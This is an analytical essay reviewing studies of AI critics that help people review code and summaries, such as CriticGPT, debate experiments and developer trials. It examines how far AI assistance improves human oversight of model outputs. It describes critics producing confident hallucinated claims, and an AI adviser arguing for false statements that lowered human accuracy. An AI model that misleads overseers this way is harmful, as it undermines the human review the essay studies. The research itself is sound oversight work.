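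McAleese and colleagues combined the comparisons using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two sources have ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a rater prefers a critique from A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A source is expected to win 50% of comparisons against a source with an equal rating and 64% against one rated 100 points lower, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The researchers can calculate a separate rating for each question, so a source can be ahead on comprehensiveness and behind on avoiding false claims.

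### Two sets of bugs, each with its own bias

One test set consists of planted bugs that OpenAI held out from training. The other consists of naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT made by itself and a first rater had noticed, scored low and clearly described.

The natural bugs favor the human arms because someone from the labeling pipeline had already found each one, which excludes any bug that such people cannot see. The set is a fair sample of the errors that human review catches, but AI help matters least for those errors. Unassisted contractors did write comprehensive critiques more often on this set than on the planted one.

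The planted bugs are harder to find and, on average, more severe. They could bias the comparison in either direction. Contractors had selected many of them because ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT missed them, which should put the models at a disadvantage. But CriticGPT had also trained on thousands of bugs planted in the same way by similar contractors, which should help it. McAleese and colleagues saw signs of this training effect. Before the search step was added, CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs, and it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs.

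A better test would use bugs that neither a reviewer nor a critic had selected, such as errors discovered only when the program failed in use. Records of such failures rarely exist for short chatbot answers.

### What the four arms showed

On the planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to those written by unassisted humans more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did. The paper gives the catch rates only in charts, which show the different model versions catching very roughly 70 to 80% of the bugs.

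On the natural bugs, the advantage was smaller. These are the overall preference rates:

| Comparison | Win rate | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone over unassisted humans | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% |
| Assisted humans over unassisted humans | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT alone over ChatGPT alone | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error to each side, so it is about half as wide as the usual 95% interval. The last column shows the figures converted to 95% intervals. All three results remain clearly above 50%, the rate expected if raters had no preference.

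Assisted humans had a win rate against unassisted humans 2.4 points lower than CriticGPT's alone. If the two estimates were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, so it is no evidence that the contractors made the critiques worse or better overall. The paper's summary of win rates does not directly compare assisted humans with CriticGPT.

The announcement, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is the 60.4% from the table, the share of comparisons in which a rater preferred an assisted critique to an unassisted one. It does not mean that reviewers found 60% more bugs or that 60% of reviewers improved.

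On both test sets, assisted humans wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than unassisted humans, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Unassisted humans' critiques had by far the fewest hallucinated problems and nitpicks, followed by those of assisted humans, CriticGPT and then ChatGPT.

Assisted humans therefore did not beat both of the other arms on either measure. McAleese and colleagues base their case for human-machine teams on the two measures taken together. Changing the length weight shifts CriticGPT's critiques from short and accurate to long and error-prone. On the natural bugs, assisted humans made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did at any setting with similar comprehensiveness.

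Humans and CriticGPT complement each other only in a limited way. Unassisted humans are the best choice for someone who wants as few false claims as possible, and someone who only wants to catch bugs could use CriticGPT alone and save the cost of the contractor. The human-CriticGPT team is best for people who care about both, as OpenAI does when it collects ratings for training. The team would lose this advantage if a later model could delete its own false comments as well as the contractors did.

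### Time, length and the choice of reviewers

Contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. The paper doesn't report a separate time for those who had CriticGPT's help, so it is unclear whether they worked for longer. They may have been faster because much of the text was already written, or slower because they had several claims to check.

Lack of reading time is a less likely explanation here than it was for the summaries. The programs with planted bugs in CriticGPT's training data average about 400 tokens, which a person can read many times in 50 minutes. McAleese and colleagues examined the human critiques and attributed the contractors' weaker results, in descending order of importance, to shorter reviews, limited knowledge of particular fields or programming libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs.

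Researchers could have controlled for short reviews by asking a group of unassisted contractors to report at least four problems, the average number of highlights in CriticGPT's critiques. If this minimum had led the group to catch many more bugs, a good part of the assisted contractors' gain would have come from writing longer lists. The group would also have made more false claims, and comparing it with CriticGPT would have shown whose additional claims were better. Without such a group, readers can't separate the value of CriticGPT's particular comments from the value of a longer critique.

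A time-matched arm would have helped less with the other two causes. Someone who doesn't know a library can look it up, but only if they suspect the bug is there. They know what to look up if a critique identifies the suspicious line.

The results also apply only to reviewers like the study's contractors. McAleese and colleagues say it is surely possible to find people who would outperform the models. The contractors are the right sample for OpenAI's purpose because they also produce the ratings that train ChatGPT, but they may not represent professional developers well. A later experiment tested professional developers with real AI reviews, near-perfect ones and none. The critiques didn't help in every task, as they made no significant difference when contractors had to pick the correct one of two contest programs.

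### Could the raters recognize a false claim?

The assisted arm's advantage over CriticGPT is that it made fewer false claims, so this result depends on how well the raters could recognize them. Raters agreed most on whether a critique included the known bug, which they had a written description of. They agreed significantly less on hallucinated problems, nitpicks and comprehensiveness. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques they preferred overall, especially on programs with no reference bug.

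In one of the paper's samples, CriticGPT reviewed an encryption program that used the Python library pycryptodome and made two complaints. The first was that the program imports the library as "Crypto" instead of its "preferred" name, "Cryptodome". The second was that the program discards the authentication tag, which would let the recipient detect tampering with the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but do not specify which. The complaint about the tag is sound, but the one about the name is wrong because pycryptodome normally installs itself as "Crypto" ("Cryptodome" belongs to a sister package). Both complaints sound equally expert, so a rater who does not know the library would have little basis for telling which is wrong.

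More experience makes it easier to judge review comments, but only up to a point. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, one of CriticGPT's developers, recalls that OpenAI hired very experienced software engineers for this task and that they still found it hard because they hadn't written the code. She had trouble even with her own code, and several times thought a comment was wrong, only to discover after an hour of work that it was right.

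Random disagreement among raters would mostly blur the differences between the arms, but a blind spot shared by raters and contractors would be worse, because it could favor the assisted arm. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques came from the same pool as the raters. Suppose CriticGPT makes a true but obscure claim that most people in this pool would take for a mistake. The contractor deletes it, and the rater, making the same error, scores the critique as more accurate without it. This cannot happen with the known bug, because the rater has its description, but it can happen with every other claim in the critique.

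The opposite error is also possible, because a plausible false claim may convince both the contractor and the rater and so go uncounted. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinations, but gives no rate. The paper reports how many comments the contractors kept, edited, deleted and added, but not how many in each group were correct, which would have measured over-reliance directly.

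A test with deliberately false critiques would settle the matter, as it would for the summaries. Researchers could also check many claims about code by running the program, for instance by trying to open a file in a directory called "/safedir2".

### The audit of "flawless" answers

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT (without the search step) on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". Most of these were not programs, unlike the answers the critic had trained on. When a critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

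The 6% accounts for what a fresh reviewer finds anyway, but it apparently covers both flagged and unflagged answers, while the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

Let *f* be the share of "flawless" answers that the critic flags, which the paper does not give. This procedure then finds a serious problem in 24% × *f* of all "flawless" answers. If the critic flags half of them, that is 12%, twice the second reviewers' rate. If it flags a quarter, that is 6%, the same as the second reviewers' rate.

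The critic might have produced the higher percentage by picking out the worse answers, or its explanations might have helped reviewers find problems they would otherwise have missed. A group of contractors who reviewed the flagged answers without seeing the critiques would separate these effects. If they had marked down 20% of the answers, most of the gain would come from selection, and if they had marked down 7%, most would come from the explanations.

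Even if the critic only selected answers for people to review, it would be useful to OpenAI. Reviewers find a serious problem four times as often in a flagged answer as in an arbitrary one, and running the critic costs far less than paying a person. Starting with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores improved this rate further, and those critiques also contained fewer hallucinated problems.

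Some of the 24% may be mistakes, however. These answers had no known flaws to check the contractors' decisions against. A contractor who sees a confident critique of a "flawless" answer may mark the answer down too readily, and the second reviewers in the other check saw no such critique.

### Newer critics without the four arms

OpenAI's later models superseded CriticGPT long ago. In June 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to use similar critics in its labeling work. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT "was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their own reviewer can read an entire code repository and run the code. They tuned it to avoid false alarms, even if it then missed some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Developers change the code after 52.7% of its comments.

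No published study appears to have repeated the four-way comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute is *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,000 historical bugs from open-source projects and traced each to the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that introduced it. AI review agents then examined each pull request without being told that it contained a bug. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its five most important findings in 71.9% of cases. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

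Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that humans and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. Neither figure comes from an experiment with people. The researchers built the benchmark so that half of its bugs are ones human reviewers caught before the change was merged and half are ones people discovered later, which fixes the human score at 50%. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs that the reviewers had missed, so the combined score is 50 + 0.642 × 50 = 82.1%.

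This sum assumes that a human reviewer would accept every correct finding from the agent and would still find everything that people found without it. Either assumption could be wrong, since CriticGPT's contractors deleted many comments and the labelers in the summary study may have searched less once they had a list. The benchmark also doesn't count false claims. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the scoring checks only whether one of them matches the known bug. Half of the study's bugs are real errors that had escaped human review, which solves a problem with CriticGPT's test sets. The study is good evidence that agents find many bugs that reviewers overlook, but it doesn't show how much a real team would gain.

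Records of everyday use cannot fill this gap, because they have no unassisted arm and count developers' reactions to comments, which may not show whether the comments are correct. A developer may ignore a correct suggestion because it is trivial, or not bother to mark a false one. The results also vary widely. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers on real projects adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with 447 comments by human reviewers. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points the humans had made, but about 40% of the many other issues it reported were meaningful.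 The small overlap suggests that ChatGPT could complement human reviewers, and the researchers plan controlled experiments to test this.

Mislabeled programs can inflate the count of false claims, as Farrag (2026) shows in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* The study, which again had no human arm, tested six recent models on judging short programs. It repeats earlier work by Jin and Chen, in which models that had to explain and fix the supposed bug rejected an average of 60.7% of the correct programs. Under the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3%. But many of the "correct" programs were faulty, and the original code for one of the benchmarks never ran the tests that should have revealed this. Farrag also found defects in another 79 programs that had passed an audit. With the corrected labels, the models rejected only 5.9% of the correct programs and accepted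 0.8% of the buggy ones.

Much of what had looked like hallucination was therefore accurate criticism that was missing from the answer key. CriticGPT's raters had no tests for most of the claims they judged, so they may also have mistaken accurate criticism for hallucination. The corrected error rates are low, but when most programs are correct, false alarms can still make up a large share of a model's objections. If 10 of 100 programs have a bug, a model with these rates flags about 9.9 of the buggy programs and 5.3 of the 90 correct ones, so roughly a third of its objections would be to programs that work.

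## When reviewers had to pick the correct answer

The labelers in the summary study and CriticGPT's contractors reported more real flaws when they had AI critiques. But to train a chatbot, developers mainly need to know which of two answers is better. It was too expensive to train chatbots on ratings collected with and without critiques, so McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training. They explain that this could be wrong because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could degrade the training.

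OpenAI did test verdicts directly in two smaller experiments, which it reported only in appendices. AI critiques made no significant difference in either.

### Why finding more flaws may not improve the verdict

Suppose a reviewer compares a correct program with a broken one. Let *d* be the chance that she notices the decisive bug in the broken program, and *f* the chance that she wrongly believes the correct program has such a bug. She rejects the program she thinks is broken, and guesses if she objects to both or to neither. If the two events are independent, she picks the correct program with probability

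d(1 − f) + ½[df + (1 − d)(1 − f)] = ½ + (d − f)/2

Her accuracy depends only on the difference between *d* and *f*. In an invented example, if critiques raise *d* from 40% to 60% and *f* from 10% to 30%, she finds 50% more real bugs but still chooses correctly 65% of the time. Even if *f* stays at 10%, the 20-point rise in *d* increases her accuracy by only 10 points, to 75%.

Nitpicks can do similar damage. A reviewer who counts complaints without considering how serious they are may choose a broken program with two untidy lines over a correct one with four.

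Every item in the known-flaw checks of both OpenAI studies had a flaw, so those checks show how critiques affect *d* but not how often critiques lead people to reject correct work.

### Choosing between two contest programs

McAleese and colleagues took difficult programming-contest problems that come with tests for whether a solution is correct. They sampled many solutions from ChatGPT until they had pairs in which one passed and the other failed. Contractors from the same pool as in the main study then had to pick the correct solution. Some of them saw an AI critique of each solution, while the others saw no critiques.

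The critiques had a small positive effect that was not significant, and McAleese and colleagues call the results "broadly negative". The experiment differed from their main study in many ways:

| | Main study | Contest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a critique of one program | Pick the working program from two |
| Programs | Answers to ordinary chatbot requests | Solutions to hard contest problems |
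| Critic | Final CriticGPT | Early critic about the size of GPT-4 |
| Critique | Best of 28 candidates from the search | One sample per solution, no search |
| Time | Median of about 50 minutes | Limit of 20 minutes |
| Running the code | Allowed | Not allowed |

The result therefore doesn't show that critiques stop helping when reviewers have only 20 minutes. McAleese and colleagues suspect the cause was an imbalance in computation. ChatGPT rarely solved problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, so the researchers had to draw many samples to get one that passed. The critic got only one attempt at each solution and couldn't spot the bugs. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts, for example, probably doesn't understand the problem well, and one critique from a similar model is unlikely to identify what is wrong with a failed attempt. The researchers did not test whether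 a critic with much more computation would have done better.

The experiment also can't rule out a modest benefit. If the critic had exposed the decisive bug in an extra 10% of the failing solutions, and the contractors had always believed it, accuracy would have risen by at most 5 percentage points, according to the formula above. To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, each arm would need about 1,470 judgments, or 490 hours of work at 20 minutes per judgment. The appendix doesn't report the number of judgments or the size of the effect.

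The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, which left plenty of room for a better critic to help. McAleese and colleagues expected this kind of test to become more useful as models improved. Their critic is now very old, so the result is weak evidence of what a critic from 2026 would do.

### Choosing between two summaries

Saunders and colleagues began their 2022 project with a similar task, in which labelers compared two summaries. There was no answer key, so the researchers asked five unassisted people to judge each comparison and treated their combined judgment as correct. They hoped to show that one person with critiques would agree with this panel more often than one person without them.

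Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while model-written critiques produced a small one that was within the noise. Labelers made comparisons faster with assistance, but this speedup did not appear in the later critique-writing experiment. The researchers switched from the comparison task to counting critiques because detecting any effect with comparisons took much more labeling.

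A panel of unassisted people is a poor standard for judging assisted labelers. If each member is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. An assisted labeler whose true accuracy rises from 70% to 80% would appear to improve by only about 7 points, because the panel wrongly marks some correct answers as errors.

The standard does more harm when a flaw is hard to see, which is when critiques are supposed to help most. Suppose a summary reads well but contains a subtle error, and an unassisted person picks the better summary only 30% of the time. The majority of five is then right 16% of the time. A labeler who always chose correctly, thanks to a critique, would score 16%, while an unassisted labeler would score 63%, mostly by making the same mistake as the panel.

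The panel may also have favored the human-written critiques. Human critics tend to notice what other people notice, so their comments could move a labeler toward the panel's opinion even if that opinion is wrong. The experiment doesn't distinguish this effect from a real difference in quality.

The choice of standard can change results a great deal. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) scored two language models on assigning 20 labels to 200 quotations. Llama's average F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.44 when the standard was the majority view of five unassisted people and 0.62 when it was GPT-4's labels. The labels are subjective, so neither standard is simply correct, but one drawn from AI output favors AI. Letting assisted people set the standard would therefore risk biasing results in favor of AI assistance.

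Saunders and colleagues suggest letting more knowledgeable people, or people with more time, determine the correct answer. They also already knew the correct answer for their pairs of summaries, in which the same labeler wrote one honest and one deliberately misleading summary. They used these pairs to test the model, but not to compare people's choices with and without critiques. Here too, the model chose better when it predicted flaws directly than when it relied on the helpfulness scores of its critiques. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score favored nitpicks over severe flaws, which would give the model the same problem as a reviewer who finds plenty to criticize in both answers.

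### Human verdicts checked against an answer key

More recent studies have used questions with known answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, drew on a pool of 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, who answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese mathematics and English exams. The participants worked alone, or saw two AI answers, or saw two AI answers and two AI critiques. A critique here compares the two answers and ends by choosing an answer itself, so it gives more than a list of flaws. The AI models were two sizes of Qwen2.5. For three pairings of exam and model, the percentages of correct answers were:

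| Exam and model | Person alone | With two AI answers | With two AI answers and two critiques | AI given the same answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 50.8 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 64.1 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.8 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. The percentages correspond to 64 questions per exam, or 192 across the three rows. Seeing the answers added 38 correct verdicts, and seeing the critiques added another 8. Those 8 are a gain of about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so the gain could be chance. When participants also saw critiques of the critiques, their accuracy fell slightly in all three rows.

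In every row, people with critiques did better than both people alone and the AI, which is consistent with complementarity. But they beat the AI by only 2 to 6 points, and each exam is too short to establish a difference that small.

In debate, which is closely related to critique, two AI models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person decides who is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant change. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which could be the false one, and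 accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, while the other groups started at about 50%. Some of its 16-point gain may therefore be a recovery from an unlucky start. The study had no group that answered twice without a debate in between, which would have shown how much. On final answers alone, the debate group beat the adviser group by about 9 points. Judging from the percentages, the two groups had roughly 92 and 80 people, so that difference has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

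Two other groups also read debates, before discussing them with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy rose in all three groups, so debate probably helps, but by less than the headline figure.

Carro and colleagues also gave the questions to AI models. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 84.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash chose it 92.9% of the time. People who had read a debate were far less accurate than either model, so asking a model would have been a better way to get correct answers to these questions.

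AI help can also make verdicts worse. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after a debate or after advice from a single AI adviser. They judged more accurately after a debate. When the adviser disagreed with what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people who started with mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

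### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Scoring only verdicts has its own weakness, because a verdict can be correct by luck. A reviewer who rejects a broken program because of an imaginary bug gets full credit. *FindTheFlaws* points out that most research on scalable oversight has checked whether judges reach the right verdict, with far less attention to whether they identify the real problem.

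Both can be scored on its five datasets, which contain long answers to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed which answers are correct and, in most of the datasets, marked or described the errors in the flawed ones. Some errors are a model's own mistakes, while others are in solutions that experts or models deliberately wrote to be flawed. A reviewer first says whether an answer is correct or flawed (the match task). If it is flawed, the reviewer must also describe the error, and a language model compares this description with the expert's (the error-grading task).

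A reviewer can reach the right verdict without identifying the error. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. One programming set contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in the argument in 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 26%. These arguments resemble a persuasive but false critique of a program that really is broken. A study that scored only verdicts would count accepting such a critique as a success.

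Error-grading is an imperfect standard because experts often describe the same problem differently. This may partly explain the low expert score on the programming set. In another check, o3 received both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question, yet its account of the first error matched the author's only 79% of the time.

The published tests cover models and unassisted experts. An experiment on critiques could give the same mix of correct and flawed answers to reviewers with and without critiques, and ask both groups for a verdict and a reason. Suppose that, out of 100 flawed answers, unassisted reviewers reject 60 and name the real error in 50, while assisted reviewers reject 80 and name it in 55. With critiques, reviewers would reject 20 more flawed answers but identify the real error in only 5 more. Comparing how often each group rejects the correct answers would show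 whether the critiques had simply made reviewers more likely to reject any answer.

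## Professional developers given a real, a near-perfect or no AI review

When AI critiques don't improve people's results, as happened with the contest programs, either the critic missed the important flaws or the reviewers made poor use of what it found. Researchers can tell these apart by giving some reviewers a critique that the researchers know is correct and complete. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, did this with 29 professional developers, who reviewed some programs without help, some with a ChatGPT review, and some with a review that the researchers had written to cover every planted flaw and presented as AI output.

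With ChatGPT's review, the developers reported more issues but no more of the planted flaws. With the near-perfect review, they usually reported all of the planted flaws. Neither review saved them time.

### Programs, flaws and arms

The researchers used six small projects, including a maze generator, a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, each in a Java and a Python version. The 12 programs were 75 to 528 lines long. After checking that the code was good, the researchers planted 48 flaws in it, one to seven per program. They modeled the flaws on a published classification of the issues reviewers find in practice. In that classification, 77% of issues concern how easy the code is to maintain, so most of the planted flaws were problems such as duplicated code, overly long methods and documentation that doesn't match the program. The others were functional errors, such as a number converter that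 used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. The researchers avoided bugs that crash the program, because developers would rarely submit such code for review.

Each developer was supposed to review three programs in one language, one in each arm. For the real AI reviews, ChatGPT (using GPT-4) responded to a one-sentence request for a detailed code review. For the near-perfect reviews, the researchers described each planted flaw and had ChatGPT reword the descriptions. In both assisted arms, the comments were already in the code editor, where developers could keep, change or delete them and add their own. As with CriticGPT's contractors, a developer who made no changes would have submitted the AI's review.

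Of the 40 developers who agreed to take part, 32 completed reviews. Tufano and colleagues selected 72 reviews by 29 developers, so that each arm had 24 reviews of the same programs. Only 18 of the 29 contributed a review to every arm. The researchers don't mention random assignment or a random order of tasks, so some differences between the arms could reflect who reviewed what. To reduce this problem, they used regressions that adjust for the program, the language and the developer's experience. To analyze whether reviewers found each planted flaw, they used a logistic regression, which models the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and also adjusted for the type of flaw. They used linear regressions for the other outcomes.

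| | Unassisted | ChatGPT review | Near-perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted flaws found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |

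The figures are averages per review unless marked otherwise. The rise from 7.7 to 11.8 reported issues is statistically significant, but the rise to 9.6 is not.

### Why ChatGPT's review did not help with the planted flaws

ChatGPT's reviews alone covered 42% of the planted flaws on average. Unassisted developers found about 50%, and developers given ChatGPT's reviews also found 50%. If ChatGPT and the developers had missed flaws independently, a developer who kept ChatGPT's correct findings and searched as hard as usual would have found about 71% (42% plus half of the remaining 58%).

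Tufano and colleagues think the supplied review biased the developers, who found hardly any planted flaws beyond those ChatGPT had listed. But the same result could occur without bias if ChatGPT mostly found the flaws that developers would have noticed anyway. Comparing how often unassisted and assisted developers found the flaws that ChatGPT missed could separate these explanations. The study's data are public, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

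The sample is also too small to rule out a useful gain. Each arm had about 96 chances to find a planted flaw (24 reviews with an average of four flaws each). In the logistic regression, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's review is almost exactly zero, but the standard error gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.5 to 2. If unassisted developers find a flaw half the time, developers with ChatGPT's review might find it anywhere from 33% to 66% of the time. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats flaws in the same review as independent. The researchers warn that the study may be underpowered.

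### What the near-perfect review adds

Developers kept practically all of the correct comments in the near-perfect reviews. This suggests that the main problem with ChatGPT's reviews was that they missed flaws, and that developers would find more flaws with a more complete critic.

Every comment in the near-perfect arm was correct, so a developer who accepted them all without reading them would also have found 100% of the planted flaws. The arm therefore doesn't show that developers can judge critiques well. It gives an upper limit on the gain from a better critic, and real critics will fall short of that limit because they make some false claims.

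Current AI reviewers fall between the two assisted arms. The best agent in the 2026 benchmark of historical bugs identified 71.9% of them, while ChatGPT identified 42% of the planted flaws here. The two sets of flaws are very different, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that the near-perfect arm is becoming the more relevant one.

Correct comments still take time to check. Developers with the near-perfect review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, while unassisted developers spent 12 minutes writing theirs. The whole review took about 15 minutes longer on average in both assisted arms than in the unassisted arm. None of the time differences was significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 time measurements as faulty. The study therefore gives no sign that AI reviews save time, but it doesn't establish that they slow people down.

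The extra minutes might explain part of the gain in reported issues. Developers with ChatGPT's review reported 4.1 more issues than unassisted developers. At their average rate, unassisted developers would have reported about 2.6 more in another 14 minutes, or fewer if they had already found the easy ones.

Confidence hardly differed between the groups. Developers with the near-perfect review usually reported every planted flaw and unassisted developers missed about half, yet their average confidence ratings were only 0.3 points apart on a five-point scale. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws remain. In a regression that adjusted for the other factors, ten more years of programming experience was associated with a 0.25-point increase in confidence, which was larger than the increase associated with either kind of AI review.

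### The claim about severe issues

Two developers who had not taken part in the study rated the severity of issues from 1 (no need to fix it before approving the code) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted flaws averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for other issues that unassisted developers found and 1.6 for other issues that ChatGPT found. The raters agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.315 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but for only 5% of issues did one rater give a 1 and the other a 3.

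According to the abstract, developers who started from ChatGPT's review found more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones. The paper's conclusion, however, is that using ChatGPT's reviews "leads to less severe issues being identified compared to manual reviews", which could mean that assisted developers found fewer severe issues. The results don't support that reading, because both groups found a median of 50% of the planted flaws and the estimated effect was zero. Accounting for severity in the regression didn't change this.

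The paper also uses "high-severity" to mean "planted", but at least half of the severity ratings for planted flaws were 2 or lower. The extra issues were mostly minor, whether ChatGPT or people found them, and the paper reports no test of the difference between 1.6 and 1.8.

The study's most quoted figure is that developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average. This averages the percentages from individual reviews. When the reviews are pooled, developers kept 7.1 out of 8.8 issues, or 81%, so they must have tended to drop a larger share of the longer lists. Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers considered most of the issues valid. However, keeping a comment required no action, and the study did not measure how many of ChatGPT's comments were correct. In one comment that the severity raters saw, ChatGPT praised a method's logic and suggested that it "might benefit from comments".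 Such nitpicks count as issues, so neither 89% nor 81% measures precision.

### Anchoring on the marked lines

Anchoring here means that reviewers pay most attention to the places the AI has marked. Across all the reviews in each arm, assisted developers did comment on fewer different lines than unassisted developers. In three unassisted reviews of the Java number converter, developers raised eight issues on lines that neither of the other two reviewers had commented on. In three reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments, developers raised only three such issues.

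Some of this overlap is automatic, because developers reviewing the same program in the same assisted arm started with the same comments on the same lines. Each developer didn't comment on significantly fewer lines with AI help. A better test is whether they stopped finding other issues. With the near-perfect review, developers reported an average of 5.6 issues beyond those supplied. Unassisted developers reported 7.7, of which roughly two were planted flaws, leaving about 5.7. By this rough count, developers with the near-perfect review found about as many other issues, though they also took longer. The same calculation doesn't work for ChatGPT's review, because it included many issues developers might have found themselves.

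Anchoring would do more harm when several people review the same code. Two developers who start from the same AI review are likely to miss many of the same flaws, so the second adds less than a second unassisted reviewer would.

Directing reviewers' attention can also help them. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment with 85 participants in which seeing existing review comments helped people find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. In another experiment, with 106 participants, people were more likely to find a bug if its file came earlier in the review. The effect of an AI's marks should therefore depend on whether it marks the right places. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human has finished, but they did not test this order. It would prevent anchoring but wouldn't save time.

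### Evidence from workplaces

Companies have since tested AI review tools on far more code than the 29 volunteers reviewed. These studies mostly measured speed and developers' reactions, and those that compared reviews with and without AI did not count how many known flaws reviewers found.

The most carefully controlled evidence on time comes from Meta, although it concerns AI-written fixes rather than critiques. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials with an unassisted arm. When a human reviewer left a comment, an AI tool generated a patch to address it. In the first trial, reviewers could see the patches and spent over 5% longer looking at each code change, even if they neither accepted nor rejected the patch. They said they felt obliged to check it. In the second trial, the tool collapsed the patches for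 reviewers, and there was no significant slowdown. Code authors still accepted patches about as often. Reviewers may therefore spend time checking AI output just because it is on the screen, as the near-perfect arm also suggests.

In a trial at the healthcare company Tata 1mg, AI review appeared to save time. Khare, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *DeputyDev*, divided pull requests into one group that their AI tool reviewed first and two unassisted control groups. Review took a median of 25 minutes with the tool, compared with 46 and 47 minutes in the control groups. The averages were much noisier, at 198 hours with the tool and 240 and 278 hours without it. The control groups' averages differed by 16% even though both groups were treated the same, and the gap between the AI group and the nearer control group was about as large. The medians are more convincing, but the researchers built the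 tool and left out the largest quarter of pull requests. They also did not measure whether the faster reviews found as many flaws, so developers could have finished sooner because they trusted the AI and read less carefully.

The same ambiguity affects a larger study at the software company Atlassian. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared about 43,600 pull requests that had AI comments with 43,000 that had none. Those with AI comments took a median of 14.4 hours from creation to merging, compared with 20.7 for the others, and received 36% fewer comments from human reviewers. The comparison was not randomized, and pull requests that the tool comments on may differ from the rest. However, both measures also fell after Atlassian introduced the tool widely.

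Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret the drop in human comments as a lighter workload. In a separate test on past pull requests, only 7% contained at least one AI comment that matched a human one in place and meaning, which suggests that the AI was not simply making the reviewers' points first. Pull request authors may have improved their code in response to the AI before a human looked at it, or human reviewers may have searched less. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a count of the flaws that remained.

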